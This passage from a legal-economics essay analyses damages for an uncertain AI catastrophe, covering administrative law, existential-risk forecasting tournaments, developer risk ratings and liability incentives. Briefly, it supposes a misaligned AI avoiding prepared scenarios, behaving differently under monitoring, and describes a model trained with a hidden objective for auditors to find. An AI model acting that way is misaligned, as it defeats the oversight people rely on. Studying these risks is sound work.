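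Masur and Posner (2016), in *Unquantified Benefits and the Problem of Regulation Under Uncertainty*, examine cases in which an agency reports no monetary value for a rule's benefits, or reports one but says it is incomplete. They find this puzzling, because an agency that leaves out some of the benefits or costs has not completed a cost-benefit analysis and must have decided on some other basis that the rule was worthwhile.

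NHTSA's omission favoured weaker standards, but an agency can also treat an unmeasured benefit as large enough to justify whatever it wants to do. The GW Regulatory Studies Center quotes Masur and Posner's warning that leaving benefits unmeasured may lead to both too little regulation and too much. A jury has to name a sum, so it cannot use an unmeasured catastrophe to justify whatever it wants.

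Masur and Posner propose that agencies should be free to guess, provided that they update the guess as they learn more. The guess would serve as a Bayesian prior and would often draw on what the agency's staff have learned from experience but never written down. This proposal suits agencies much better than juries, because jurors rarely have experience of the risk and cannot revise their verdict a few years later. A court could follow the proposal only by making the award in stages.

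A recent Environmental Protection Agency decision shows how officials can misuse a refusal to quantify. In January 2026, in a rule on pollution from new gas turbines, the agency stopped putting a monetary value on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone, though it continued to estimate the emissions themselves. It said its earlier analyses had implied more precision than the science could support. In 2024, the agency had estimated that a stricter limit on fine particles would bring net benefits of up to $46 billion in 2032.

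A spokeswoman said that the agency still considered and valued the effects on health even though it no longer monetised them, much the same distinction that NHTSA's lawyers had drawn. The agency's complaint about false precision may be fair, but it could have published a wider range instead. Researchers have compared death rates at different levels of fine particles for decades, so there is far less uncertainty about the particles' effects than about an AI catastrophe. Strict limits look like a pure loss if a rule's costs appear in dollars and its health benefits do not.

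### Rationally arbitrary decisions

NHTSA had evidence it could have used, but sometimes an official has to decide when the evidence doesn't favour any of the options. Vermeule argues that judges should then accept the decision even if it is arbitrary. He calls a decision "rationally arbitrary" if the official has a good reason to make some choice (a second-order reason) but no reason to choose one option over another (a first-order reason).

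One of Vermeule's examples is the flat-tailed horned lizard of the western Sonoran Desert. The Secretary of the Interior had to decide whether to list it as threatened. Researchers used to estimate its numbers by counting droppings, but by then both sides agreed that this method did not work. A newer method, catching and marking lizards and then seeing how many are caught again, had not yet produced reliable figures. Richard Murphy, who reviewed Vermeule's article for Jotwell, notes that the only available study of this kind included a warning about its sparse data.

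The Secretary decided against listing the lizard, partly because he found that it survived across most of its range. The Ninth Circuit overturned this decision in 2009, reasoning that a lack of evidence of the lizards' decline was not evidence of their survival. Vermeule replies that the Secretary had no evidence of a decline either, and that he had to guess because the law required him to decide. Judge John Noonan, who dissented, thought that if the question came down to guessing, the court might as well defer to the Secretary.

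Vermeule suggests that judges can recognise such cases by imagining that the agency had made the opposite choice and asking whether they could overturn it on the same ground. If the Secretary had listed the lizard, opponents of the listing could have complained that no evidence showed a decline. When both choices fail for the same reason, there may have been no better-reasoned choice. Vermeule adds that persistent disagreement among experts is further evidence that reasons cannot settle the choice. Judges could also ask the agency to say so openly, since an agency that often appears in court would not want them to catch it making a false claim.

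He finds a different sort of uncertainty in *Tri-Valley CAREs v. U.S. Department of Energy* (2012). The Department wanted to open a laboratory for dangerous pathogens at Lawrence Livermore, which also conducts nuclear weapons research. Because of *Mothers for Peace*, the Ninth Circuit had already sent the project back for the Department to consider the threat of a terrorist attack. The Department then used an Army model of accidental releases and concluded that a release would do only modest harm and was unlikely, though it could not say how unlikely. The challengers' experts objected that accidents are a poor guide to deliberate attacks.

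The court upheld the decision because an agency may rely on its own qualified experts when experts disagree. Vermeule supports this result and explains that the disagreement was so hard to settle because terrorists can read the Department's analysis. If it suggests that the risk is low, they may attack because they think the Department is complacent, or go elsewhere because they think an attack would achieve little. The choice of model could therefore change the risk, and nobody could know in which direction.

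Vermeule would even allow an agency to toss a coin, which would at least be impartial. But he does not excuse an agency that could easily have found out more. He approves of a court decision that made the National Park Service study the effects of allowing more cruise ships into Glacier Bay, Alaska, because its own records showed that it could reduce the uncertainty cheaply. If nobody can tell whether more research would help, he would let the agency decide when to stop researching.

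### Do reasons run out?

Kessler and Sabel (2021), in *The Uncertain Future of Administrative Law*, reply that agencies still have reasons for their decisions under uncertainty. They think Vermeule pictures a lone official who has poor evidence and can only guess. In their account, agencies usually anticipate uncertainty. They can monitor threatened species, pool information with the people they regulate, require companies to report failures, and make provisional decisions that they later correct. Even if judges cannot judge the substance, they can examine this process by asking whether the agency looked at all the available evidence, considered competing views and made it easy for people to dissent.

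Kessler and Sabel also want judges to ask how the agency came to lack the information. They argue that in many of the cases that seem to call for a coin toss, somebody had designed or run a poor system for collecting data. The lizard case partly supports them. The government first proposed listing the species in 1993, and by 2009 there was still no reliable count. The Secretary may have had no better choice than to guess, but a court could still ask why nobody had found a better way to count lizards. Somebody has to decide in the meantime, however, and Kessler and Sabel accept that inquiry can fail and that some decisions are urgent and irreversible.

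The legal profession expects officials to give reasons, and Vermeule thinks this encourages agencies to invent justifications for what are really guesses. Murphy, who reviewed Vermeule's work for Jotwell, asks whether these fictions might have benefits that officials would lose if they told the truth. He doesn't say what the benefits are. One might be that officials who have to write down a justification sometimes discover they don't have one and change their minds.

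Vermeule's approach describes the Supreme Court better than it describes the Ninth Circuit. Gersen and Vermeule (2016), in *Thin Rationality Review*, counted 64 cases in which the Court had ruled, since its 1982 term, on whether an agency had acted arbitrarily. The agencies lost five, a success rate of 92%. Some cases are hard to classify, but even the count least favourable to their argument gives about 88%. The Court's deference in *Baltimore Gas*, where it accepted an optimistic assumption about nuclear waste, was therefore not unusual. Because the Court chooses which cases to hear, these figures do not measure how often agencies act reasonably.

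### From an agency to a jury

An award in the invented case would meet the mirror-image test. If the jury chose $1 billion, the developer could object that the evidence did not favour that figure over $100 million, and the plaintiff could make the reverse objection if the jury chose $100 million. If a judge treated the jury as Vermeule would treat an agency, the judge would therefore have to uphold any award from $1 million to $10 billion.

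But a civil court does not have to guess. The Secretary had to decide for or against listing the lizard, whereas a court can reject any part of a claim that the plaintiff fails to prove. Noonan's argument for deference relies on the burden of proof. People who challenge an agency's decision have to show that it was arbitrary, so the agency wins if the evidence is evenly balanced. In a damages case the burden is on the plaintiff, so a jury that finds the evidence evenly balanced has to decide for the developer instead of guessing.

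Juries also lack the policymaking authority that Congress gives agencies, and the Supreme Court is suspicious of their punitive damages awards. In *Cooper Industries v. Leatherman Tool Group* (2001), it required appeals courts to decide for themselves whether a punitive award is unconstitutionally large, instead of deferring to the trial judge. It would be odd to combine this scrutiny with a rule that lets the jury pick any figure it likes.

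A court that applied the burden of proof strictly would still award something for the catastrophe. The plaintiff cannot prove that the probability of catastrophe was 1 in 1,000 or even 1 in 100,000, but every expert agrees that it was at least 1 in 10 million. She has therefore proved an expected harm of $1 million, and the court would award that amount.

Defenders of a zero award can reply that experts in a real case would seldom agree on a minimum probability. If the developer found a credible witness who put the probability at 1 in 1 billion, the proven harm would fall to $10,000, far less than the cost of calling the witness. This is a good practical reason to leave the catastrophe out when the proven harm is trivial. It would not justify a zero award if the experts agreed that the probability was at least 1 in 10,000, because the proven harm would then be $1 billion.

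The developer may also be to blame for the missing evidence. Suppose it cancelled a $2 million series of tests that would probably have narrowed the range. That would clearly answer Kessler and Sabel's question about how the information came to be missing, and *Bigelow* would give the court a reason to resolve doubts against the developer. If the court resolved every doubt that way, it would again arrive at the $10 billion award. It could instead treat the cancelled tests as evidence of recklessness, which would expose the developer to ordinary punitive damages without anyone having to guess what the tests would have found.

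### The award without the catastrophe

If the court refuses to quantify the catastrophe, the award includes nothing for it. The developer still owes the injured woman $20 million in compensation. If she proves malice or recklessness, the jury can add ordinary punitive damages, subject to the constitutional limits.

| What the plaintiff proves | Punitive damages | Total award |
|---|---|---|
| Injury only, under strict liability | $0 | $20 million |
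| Recklessness, with a limit equal to compensation | Up to $20 million | Up to $40 million |
| Recklessness, with a limit of nine times compensation | Up to $180 million | Up to $200 million |

One argument for refusing to assign a number is that experts may be unable to support one with admissible testimony. *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993) required federal judges to exclude unreliable expert testimony. Judges may consider, among other things, whether anyone has tested the expert's method and how often it produces errors. Under *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), they may also exclude an opinion if only the expert's word connects it to the data. A witness who put the chance of catastrophe at exactly 1 in 20,000 would struggle to meet these standards, though she could reliably describe a range.

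Another argument is that a court needs reasons to justify taking someone's money. In a 1978 essay, the legal philosopher Lon Fuller held that adjudication differs from other ways of making decisions because the people affected can present evidence and reasoned arguments to the decision-maker. A developer cannot usefully argue against a figure that the evidence neither supports nor contradicts. A court that leaves out the catastrophe can say that the evidence does not determine an amount and that the legislature is free to set one.

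Refusal also gives developers fairer notice of what they might have to pay. In *BMW of North America v. Gore*, the Supreme Court said that people are entitled to know in advance what conduct can be penalized and how severe the penalty may be. When the developer released its system, nobody could have told it whether the expected harm from a catastrophe was $1 million or $10 billion. Under the ordinary rules, it could have worked out that punitive damages were unlikely to exceed nine times the cost of the injuries its system caused.

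These are strong arguments against a court choosing $5 billion from the middle of the range. They are weaker as a defence of choosing zero, because the experts in the invented case could reliably testify to the $1 million minimum and the developer could have foreseen it. Refusing to assign a number also makes the award depend on the injury instead of the danger.

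## Do estimates of AI catastrophe carry usable information?

Whether a court should leave the catastrophe out of its award depends on how good the available estimates of the catastrophe's probability are. If the estimates carry real information, the court can multiply their average by the loss, as a Bayesian would. If they show only that the probability lies within some range, the court needs a rule for ranges, such as maxmin expected utility or the Hurwicz rule. If they don't show even that, the court can still take precautions or refuse to assign a number. Since 2022, hundreds of people have given researchers estimates of the dangers of AI, and some of their shorter-term forecasts have since proved right or wrong.

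### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Forecasters usually improve by finding out quickly whether they were right. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) that forecasting tournaments are therefore poorly suited to threats to humanity's survival, where feedback is slow and good short-term proxies are hard to find, though Karger and Tetlock later helped to run a tournament on such threats.

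The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 169 people for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. Some were experts on dangers such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics, and others were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions over periods of up to about two years. Participants answered 172 questions, explained their reasons and tried to persuade one another, with money for those who succeeded. Because no one could be paid for correctly predicting human extinction, the organisers also rewarded participants for predicting each other's forecasts.

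The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100 from all causes, and the median superforecaster 1%. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* explains that "extinction" meant fewer than 5,000 people remained. For a catastrophe that killed more than a tenth of humanity, the medians were 20% for experts and 9% for superforecasters. The groups disagreed most about AI, with the median expert giving about a 3% chance of extinction from it and the median superforecaster 0.38%.

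Four months of discussion hardly changed the participants' minds. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, find this puzzling if the participants were Bayesians weighing evidence, because people who share their evidence should usually move closer together. They suggest that participants looked for confirmation of their existing views, and did so more freely when their forecasts could not soon be proved wrong. The people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was.

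In comments on the announcement, some participants gave a simpler explanation for the lack of agreement, complaining that the debate took place in written threads and that replies could take more than a week. About half the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. The experts were also an unusual sample, since 42% of them, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long treated AI as a grave danger. The lack of agreement may therefore reflect the tournament as much as the evidence on AI.

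Participants who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates for pandemics and nuclear war. They could have a good reason for this, such as a belief that governments cope badly with any emergency. But a lawyer cross-examining an expert witness would want to know how much of the witness's estimate was based on the AI system itself and how much on the witness's general outlook.

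The estimates behind the medians also vary widely. A commenter on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* calculated that the middle 90% of the tournament's estimates of extinction from AI, leaving out seven participants, ran from about 1 in 1 million to 37%. The highest of these is almost 400,000 times the lowest, a much wider spread than in the invented case, where the experts can't agree on a range narrower than a factor of 10,000.

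### Percentages and odds

When people have no settled views, the wording of a question can affect their estimates more than the danger does. The institute also surveyed the public about human extinction by 2100. According to *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's* (2025), the median answer was 5% when respondents gave a percentage and 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower, when they answered as "1 in X". The examples given with the question may explain part of the difference.

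Jurors are members of the public. With a $10 trillion loss, the first answer would produce an award of $500 billion and the second about $670,000. A judge could reduce the effect by telling the jury what range the experts accept, but the verdict form might still influence which figure the jury chose within that range. An employee of the institute, commenting in a personal capacity, thought experts and superforecasters were probably less susceptible, though researchers had studied forecasts of low probabilities very little.

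### How the forecasts turned out

By 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 of the 172 questions. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* reports that both the experts and the superforecasters had underestimated progress in AI. Four of the questions concerned language models' scores on three standard tests and a gold-medal performance by an AI system at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which came in July 2025. On average, the experts had given the actual results of these four questions a probability of 24.6%, and the superforecasters 9.7%. For the Olympiad result alone, the figures were 8.6% and 2.3%.

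The four results were not independent, because the same advances in language models lay behind all of them. If they had been independent, they would favour the experts' probabilities over the superforecasters' by about 65 to 1. Across all 38 questions, which also covered subjects such as renewable energy and nuclear weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both had been too optimistic about climate technology, and the experts had made larger errors than the superforecasters on the cost of green hydrogen and the amount of carbon dioxide that machines would remove from the air.

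Individual forecasters did no better than two simple formulas, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The formulas did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. This is a serious problem for scoring forecasts of catastrophe. A common measure, the Brier score, squares the gap between the forecast and the outcome. If no catastrophe occurs, a forecaster who said 1 in 1,000 receives a penalty of one millionth, and one who said 1 in 10 million receives practically none. Their scores are almost identical, although the awards based on their forecasts would be $10 billion and $1 million.

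The tournament gives courts no reason to put more trust in a forecaster's estimate of extinction risk because that forecaster did well on questions with known answers. The institute found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their views about long-term risks, and the most accurate forecasters included both optimists and pessimists.

The median forecast was more accurate than the typical individual forecaster by about one standard deviation, which favours combining several experts' estimates over relying on one. But averaging cancels only the errors that forecasters don't share, and nearly all of these forecasters had underestimated AI progress.

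### The surveys of 2025 and 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys AI scientists, people in industry, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters every month through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (*What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*). In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that about half the variation in experts' forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the other half from each expert's uncertainty about her own answer. Much of the range might therefore remain even if the experts in a lawsuit settled every dispute between them.

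Readers of such surveys can also mistake what a percentage refers to. The panel asked experts what share of panellists would say in 2030 that the world most resembled a scenario of rapid AI progress. The average answer was 23%, which the Forecasting Research Institute first presented as the probability of that scenario. The institute corrected the wording after critics objected, according to a comment on its *Introducing LEAP* (2025). A forecast of how other people will vote isn't a probability that they will be right, and an expert report that confused the two would deserve to be challenged in court.

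The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes another wave of the survey, which asked panellists how likely AI was to directly cause a catastrophe that killed more than 10% of the world's population. It also asked about a smaller harmful event involving AI. Comparing the answers to the two questions could help show what experts and superforecasters disagree about. Their median estimates of extinction from AI differed by a factor of eight in 2022. If the two groups agreed about smaller events, they would probably be disagreeing about how often a serious accident would grow into something far worse, which a jury would also have to judge after a near-miss.

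### From all AI to one model

Participants in the tournament forecast harm from any AI system by 2100, but the court's formula for the award requires the probability that one company's system, released on a particular date, would cause a catastrophe. Even an accurate forecast of the overall risk would give the court only an upper limit on that probability. Someone who believes there is a 3% chance that some AI system will cause the disaster cannot consistently give one system more than 3%. That limit is useless in the invented case, because the experts already agree on a maximum of 1 in 1,000.

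To estimate the risk from one system, the court would have to divide the total risk among systems. As an illustration, one could assume that every release is equally dangerous and apply the tournament's two median probabilities of extinction from AI to the invented loss of $10 trillion.

| Comparable releases by 2100 | Award from the experts' 3% | Award from the superforecasters' 0.38% |
|---|---|---|
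| 100 | $3 billion | $380 million |
| 1,000 | $300 million | $38 million |
| 10,000 | $30 million | $3.8 million |

The largest of these awards is about 800 times the smallest. Choosing between the experts' and the superforecasters' estimates changes the award by a factor of eight, and the number of releases, which the tournament's forecasters were not asked about, changes it by a factor of a hundred. Equal shares are also implausible. Most of the danger may come from a few very capable systems that nobody has built yet, in which case an ordinary medical system's share would be tiny.

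The average would be more useful as a starting point. An insurer begins with the rate of fires among similar buildings and then adjusts for a building's wiring, and a court could begin with the average risk for AI systems and adjust for the test results of the system in question. But the insurer has records showing how much more often badly wired buildings burn, and no such records exist for AI catastrophes. An expert who multiplied the average by ten because of a worrying test would be relying on her own judgment for the most important number, the multiplier.

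Population-wide forecasts might still help the plaintiff on the narrower point of whether the danger was foreseeable. Weil would have the jury use the probability a reasonable person would have estimated at the time of release. If hundreds of informed people had put the danger from AI in general well above zero, a developer would struggle to argue that no reasonable person would have considered it.

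### Developers' own ratings

Documents that developers publish about their own systems at least concern the right model. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, issues a report called a system card with each major release, and its 2026 cards use words such as "low" for the risk from misalignment. In an October 2025 pilot report on sabotage, it called the risk that misaligned actions by its models would contribute to a catastrophe "very low, but not completely negligible". These phrases rank the danger without giving a probability. In ordinary English, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1 million are both very low, but in the invented case they correspond to $1 billion and $10 million.

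People who agree on a phrase may disagree about its meaning. In 1951 American intelligence officials approved an estimate calling a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who helped write it, later asked his colleagues what odds they had meant, and their answers ran from 20% to 80%. The gap could be much wider for rare events, because "very low" has no obvious lower limit.

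An organisation can attach numbers to the words it uses for risk. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* says that many risk-management frameworks regard a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as "intolerable". If a developer defined "low" as, say, between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000, a jury would at least know that it was choosing a figure between $100 million and $1 billion. Outsiders would still need to know how the developer decided that the system's risk was low.

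Verbal ratings are more useful for deciding whether a developer is liable than for deciding how much it owes. A developer that calls a risk "not completely negligible" has acknowledged it, which could help a plaintiff show that the company knowingly took the risk. Under Chief Judge Preston's test in *Telstra*, the developer has to show that a credible threat is absent or negligible, and its own report would make that difficult.

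### When the list of outcomes is incomplete

All the range rules depend on knowing what might happen. A court can't apply maximin if the worst outcome is missing from its list, or calculate regret for an event that nobody has thought of. Not knowing the possible outcomes is ignorance, which goes further than Knightian uncertainty. A Bayesian could reserve some probability for "something else", but she couldn't calculate the expected loss without knowing how much harm that outcome would do.

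Sunstein points out that ignorance can turn into uncertainty, and uncertainty into risk, as people learn more. This can be a reason to delay a decision, but an official who lacks the information to decide will usually also lack the information to judge how much harm waiting would do.

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that ignorance is the central problem with frontier AI (the most capable systems). A regulator testing a new drug knows what liver damage looks like and mainly wants to know how often the drug will cause it. Many of the harms frontier AI could cause have never happened, and no one has thought of them. People also tend to assume that nothing worse can happen than what already has.

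Their proposal builds on an existing American exercise. Under a federal programme for terrorism insurance, the government asks insurers to estimate their losses from attacks that have never taken place. In one scenario, a car bomb spreads radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta. The scenario specifies the quantity of explosive, the wind and the area of contamination. The insurers calculate what they would pay for damaged buildings, interrupted business and injured workers.

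Carpenter and colleagues would have one group write a detailed account of an AI catastrophe, including the points at which someone could have prevented it. A separate group of insurance underwriters would then estimate how likely the event is in a given period and how much it would cost. An agency would add these figures to those for harms that have already occurred, publish the result and commission another scenario about a danger not yet imagined.

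The mathematics is simple at its core. If λ is the expected number of such events a year and ξ is the average loss from each, the expected loss a year is λξ. An analyst who doesn't speculate systematically notices the danger only with some probability π, so on average she underestimates the expected loss by:

(1 − π) × λ × ξ

If a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening each year, the expected loss is $1 billion a year. An analyst with a one-in-five chance of thinking of it will, on average, leave $800 million of that annual loss out of her estimate. Organised speculation is less beneficial if she gets better at imagining dangers on her own, and under the model another round of it is justified only when its expected benefit exceeds its cost.

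This shows that leaving real dangers out of a total makes the total too low, but not that underwriters can estimate λ, because the model uses their estimates as the standard for judging everyone else's. Carpenter and colleagues allow for errors in estimating the size of losses but assume that these errors average out to zero. They concede that without an actual catastrophe there is no "reality check". They don't test the process on AI scenarios, and in their Atlanta example insurers mainly have to estimate the loss, which is easier than estimating its probability.

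Detail may even make the probability harder to judge. Carpenter and colleagues favour rich scenarios, which are better for estimating damage. Each added detail makes a story less likely, but people often judge a detailed story to be more likely. In a 1982 experiment, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely a break in relations between the United States and the Soviet Union was. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that such a break would follow. The second group gave the higher probability, even though the combination cannot be more likely than the break alone.

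Separating the writers from the underwriters is supposed to guard against this, because underwriters have no stake in the story and can assign a very low probability to a frightening one. Carpenter and colleagues also consider the case where the underwriters share the writers' alarm. One exaggerated estimate could then push the total past the threshold at which a regulator bans a system, particularly in the early rounds, when there are few other estimates to dilute it.

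They acknowledge other gaps. The basic model treats catastrophes as independent, although one successful attack might inspire others, and damage to a power grid would spread to banks and transport. A misaligned AI system might deliberately avoid the scenarios that people had prepared for. They suggest keeping some scenarios secret for that reason, although this means sharing less information. However many rounds take place, the process gives no information about dangers that no one has imagined yet.

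For a damages award, those remaining dangers might not count anyway, because Weil's reasonable person can consider only dangers she could have known about before release. A published scenario would change what she could have known, so a developer that ignored a disaster underwriters had publicly priced could no longer argue that nobody had thought of it. The invented case doesn't raise this issue, because both sides already agree on what the catastrophe would have been.

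### What would settle the matter

Waiting for catastrophes is neither acceptable nor practical as a way of testing the estimates. If releases were independent and equally risky, 3,000 of them without a catastrophe would show, with 95% confidence, that the probability per release was below about 1 in 1,000. Showing that it was below 1 in 10 million would take about 30 million releases without a catastrophe.

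Lesser incidents happen often enough that forecasts of them can be scored. Suppose evaluators estimate each of 500 systems' chance of a serious security breach in its first year, and the estimates average 2%. If about ten breaches follow, the estimates are right on average, and if forty follow, they are much too low. The evaluators should also do better than a formula that gives every system 2%, because a court needs to know that they can tell dangerous systems from safe ones. Incident reports like those California now requires could supply some of the data. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes forecasts of near-term results on METR's tests. Researchers can check these forecasts soon, but they measure skill at predicting capabilities, not harm.

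Accurate forecasts of small incidents would justify more confidence in forecasts of large ones only if the two kinds of incident have similar causes. The tournament found no link between forecasters' short-range accuracy and their long-range views, though its questions were mostly about broad trends rather than failures of particular systems. Its next large group of questions can be scored in 2030, which will show whether eight-year forecasts are more informative.

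Agreement between independent teams would be another kind of evidence. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a 2023 project that brought together 11 people sceptical of AI catastrophe and 11 worried about it. They spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and talking. A court or regulator could give two such groups access to the same model and have each write down its range before seeing the other's. If the groups reached similar figures despite their opposite outlooks, those figures would be more likely to reflect the model.

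The teams might still share a mistaken assumption, so someone should also test them on models with known defects. Anthropic researchers tried something like this in 2025, when they trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and challenged four teams to discover it, and three did. An evaluator with a record of finding planted defects without raising false alarms would be a much stronger witness than one with only credentials.

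The estimates could be useful without being exact. Suppose tested and independent teams narrowed the range in the invented case to between 1 in 50,000 and 1 in 20,000. The expected harm would then be between $200 million and $500 million. Under the Hurwicz rule, a court that put a weight of 0.1 on the worst case would award $230 million, and one that used a weight of 0.9 would award $470 million. With the present range, the same two courts would award about $1 billion and $9 billion.

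## How each rule changes what AI developers do

Until better estimates narrow the range of probabilities, the court's choice of rule largely determines what a developer owes. Weil designed his award to make developers more careful, but a developer deciding whether to buy a safeguard compares its cost with how much it would reduce the award. That reduction can be small or zero even when the award is enormous.

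### One safeguard under every rule

Suppose the developer in the invented case could have bought a safeguard for $200 million that halves the probability of catastrophe. The experts' estimates of that probability would then range from 1 in 20 million to 1 in 2,000, and the expected harm would range from $500,000 to $5 billion. Assume for now that a near-miss is certain, that the court gives credit for the safeguard, and that the developer can pay any award.

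| Rule | Award without the safeguard | Award with it | Saving | Does the developer buy it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal to quantify | $0 | $0 | $0 | No |
| Lowest probability in the range | $1 million | $500,000 | $500,000 | No |
| Proportional regret | $100 million | $50 million | $50 million | No |
| Log-uniform prior | $1.09 billion | $543 million | $543 million | Yes |
| Equal weights on best and worst | $5.0 billion | $2.5 billion | $2.5 billion | Yes |
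| Maxmin expected utility | $10 billion | $5 billion | $5 billion | Yes |

The safeguard is worth its cost to society if the true probability of catastrophe without it is above 1 in 25,000. At that probability, the expected harm is $400 million, and the safeguard halves it. But the awards depend on the experts' range, not on the true probability, so under any given rule the developer makes the same decision whether that probability is 1 in 10 million or 1 in 1,000.

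If the developer skips the safeguard and the probability is 1 in 1,000, society loses $4.8 billion. If the developer buys it and the probability is 1 in 10 million, society wastes $199.5 million. For this purchase alone, a court that wanted to limit regret should therefore prefer a rule that makes the developer buy the safeguard. The Hurwicz rule does so with any α above about 0.04, but a higher α also makes the developer buy more expensive safeguards. Under maxmin expected utility, the developer would pay up to $5 billion for this safeguard, even though it prevents only $500,000 of expected harm if the probability is 1 in 10 million.

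Ordinary punitive damages would not persuade the developer to buy the safeguard if the court refused to quantify the catastrophe. Suppose leaving out the safeguard counted as recklessness, and the court imposed punitive damages of nine times the woman's compensation. Buying the safeguard would then save the developer $180 million, but the safeguard costs $200 million. A fixed statutory sum of $500 million would not reward buying the safeguard unless it also made the near-miss less likely. Plain maximin ignores probability, so a safeguard that only makes the catastrophe less likely saves nothing under that rule.

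A regulator applying the precautionary principle could order the safeguard if it knew the safeguard existed and thought the cost proportionate. An assurance bond would leave the choice to the developer. If the bond equals the highest expected harm and borrowing costs 5%, halving the range cuts the annual interest from $500 million to $250 million, so the safeguard pays for itself in less than a year.

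When nobody knows the probability of a catastrophe, it is hard to know whether a safeguard halves it. *Ambiguity and Accident Law* (Chakravarty and Kelsey, 2016) raises this difficulty, so its economic model assumes that care reduces the size of the damage rather than its probability. Sometimes the reduction can still be known. A monitor that stops half of all dangerous actions halves the risk, whatever the risk was, as long as it works equally well on the actions that would cause a catastrophe. To get the lower award, the developer would have to prove that the monitor works equally well on those actions, and a misaligned system might behave differently when taking them.

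The savings also shrink if the near-miss may never happen. If Weil's formula is read as using realised harm, a developer with a one-in-ten chance of a near-miss expects to pay a tenth of each award. The safeguard then saves an expected $500 million under maxmin expected utility and $250 million under equal weights, so the developer still buys it. Under the log-uniform prior, it saves only $54 million, so the developer doesn't buy it.

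### A developer that can pay only $3 billion

If the near-miss is again certain but the developer can pay at most $3 billion, the safeguard saves it less. Under maxmin expected utility, the developer owes $10 billion without the safeguard and $5 billion with it, but pays $3 billion either way, so the safeguard saves it nothing. (If the $200 million would come out of the same $3 billion, the developer loses nothing by spending it, but has no reason to do so.) Under equal weights, it pays $3 billion without the safeguard and $2.5 billion with it, so the saving falls from $2.5 billion to about $0.5 billion.

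| α | Award without the safeguard | Award with it | What the developer saves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | $1.0 billion | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion |
| 0.3 | $3.0 billion | $1.5 billion | $1.5 billion |
| 0.5 | $5.0 billion | $2.5 billion | $0.5 billion |
| 0.6 | $6.0 billion | $3.0 billion | $0 |
| 1 | $10.0 billion | $5.0 billion | $0 |

Economists call this the judgment-proof problem, a name from a 1986 article by Steven Shavell. Here, a higher award deters more only until it reaches what the developer can pay. Beyond that point, each extra dollar weakens the developer's reason to buy the safeguard, and above $6 billion it has none. The developer buys the safeguard only if the award without it would be between $400 million and $5.6 billion. A court that chose the harshest rule because it feared the system most would therefore get no more care from this developer than a court that awarded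 nothing for the catastrophe.

Liability may still affect whether the developer releases the system at all. Suppose the chance of a near-miss is one in ten, and ignore the effect of the system's earnings on what the developer can pay. Releasing the system costs the developer an expected $300 million, so the developer would hold back a system that would earn $200 million but release one that would earn $500 million. A developer able to pay the full $10 billion would expect to lose $1 billion without the safeguard, or $700 million with it, including the safeguard's cost, and would hold back both systems. The same award can therefore drive a rich developer out of a market and leave that market to a poorer one that takes less care.

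A developer may also deliberately limit what it can be made to pay by putting a risky system in a subsidiary with few assets. Compulsory insurance, which Weil favours, would counter this. If every developer had to carry $10 billion of cover, the safeguard would cut the insurer's expected payment from $1 billion to $500 million at the same one-in-ten chance. The insurer would then have a reason to reduce the premium, provided it could check that the safeguard worked. Otherwise it would charge the same premium with or without the safeguard, and the developer would again lose its incentive to add it.

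### Preventing the near-miss and not the catastrophe

Because Weil's award follows a near-miss, a developer can also reduce its expected bill by making near-misses rarer. Suppose a cheap patch cuts the chance of a near-miss from 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 by preventing small, visible injuries, but does nothing to prevent the catastrophe. On the realised reading, maxmin expected utility would make the patch worth $900 million to a developer that can pay in full, compared with $500 million for the safeguard. The patch is the better buy for the developer, but it also removes the warning that might have led somebody to withdraw the system.

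The reading that uses expected harm removes this temptation in principle, because the award rises as the injury becomes less likely. The court would multiply the $10 billion by ten if the injury had a 1 in 10 chance and by a hundred if it had a 1 in 100 chance, so the expected bill would be $10 billion either way. But the awards would be $100 billion and $1 trillion, and the developer with $3 billion could pay only $3 billion of either. The patch would therefore still cut its expected bill from $300 million to $30 million.

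Weil intends the elasticity term in his formula to guard against such patches, but it only divides money among plaintiffs, so it has no effect when there is just one. In the invented case, the court would have to consider at an earlier stage, when deciding whether to award anything for the catastrophe, how closely the injury was tied to it.

### What each rule pays developers to find out

A developer also chooses how much to learn about its system. Suppose tests would show whether the probability of catastrophe is above or below 1 in 10,000. A good result would narrow the range to between 1 in 10 million and 1 in 10,000, and a bad one to between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000.

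| Rule | Award without tests | After a good result | After a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maxmin expected utility | $10 billion | $1 billion | $10 billion |
| Equal weights | $5.0 billion | $0.5 billion | $5.5 billion |
| Log-uniform prior | $1.09 billion | $145 million | $3.9 billion |
| Proportional regret | $100 million | $32 million | $3.2 billion |
| Lowest probability in the range | $1 million | $1 million | $1 billion |
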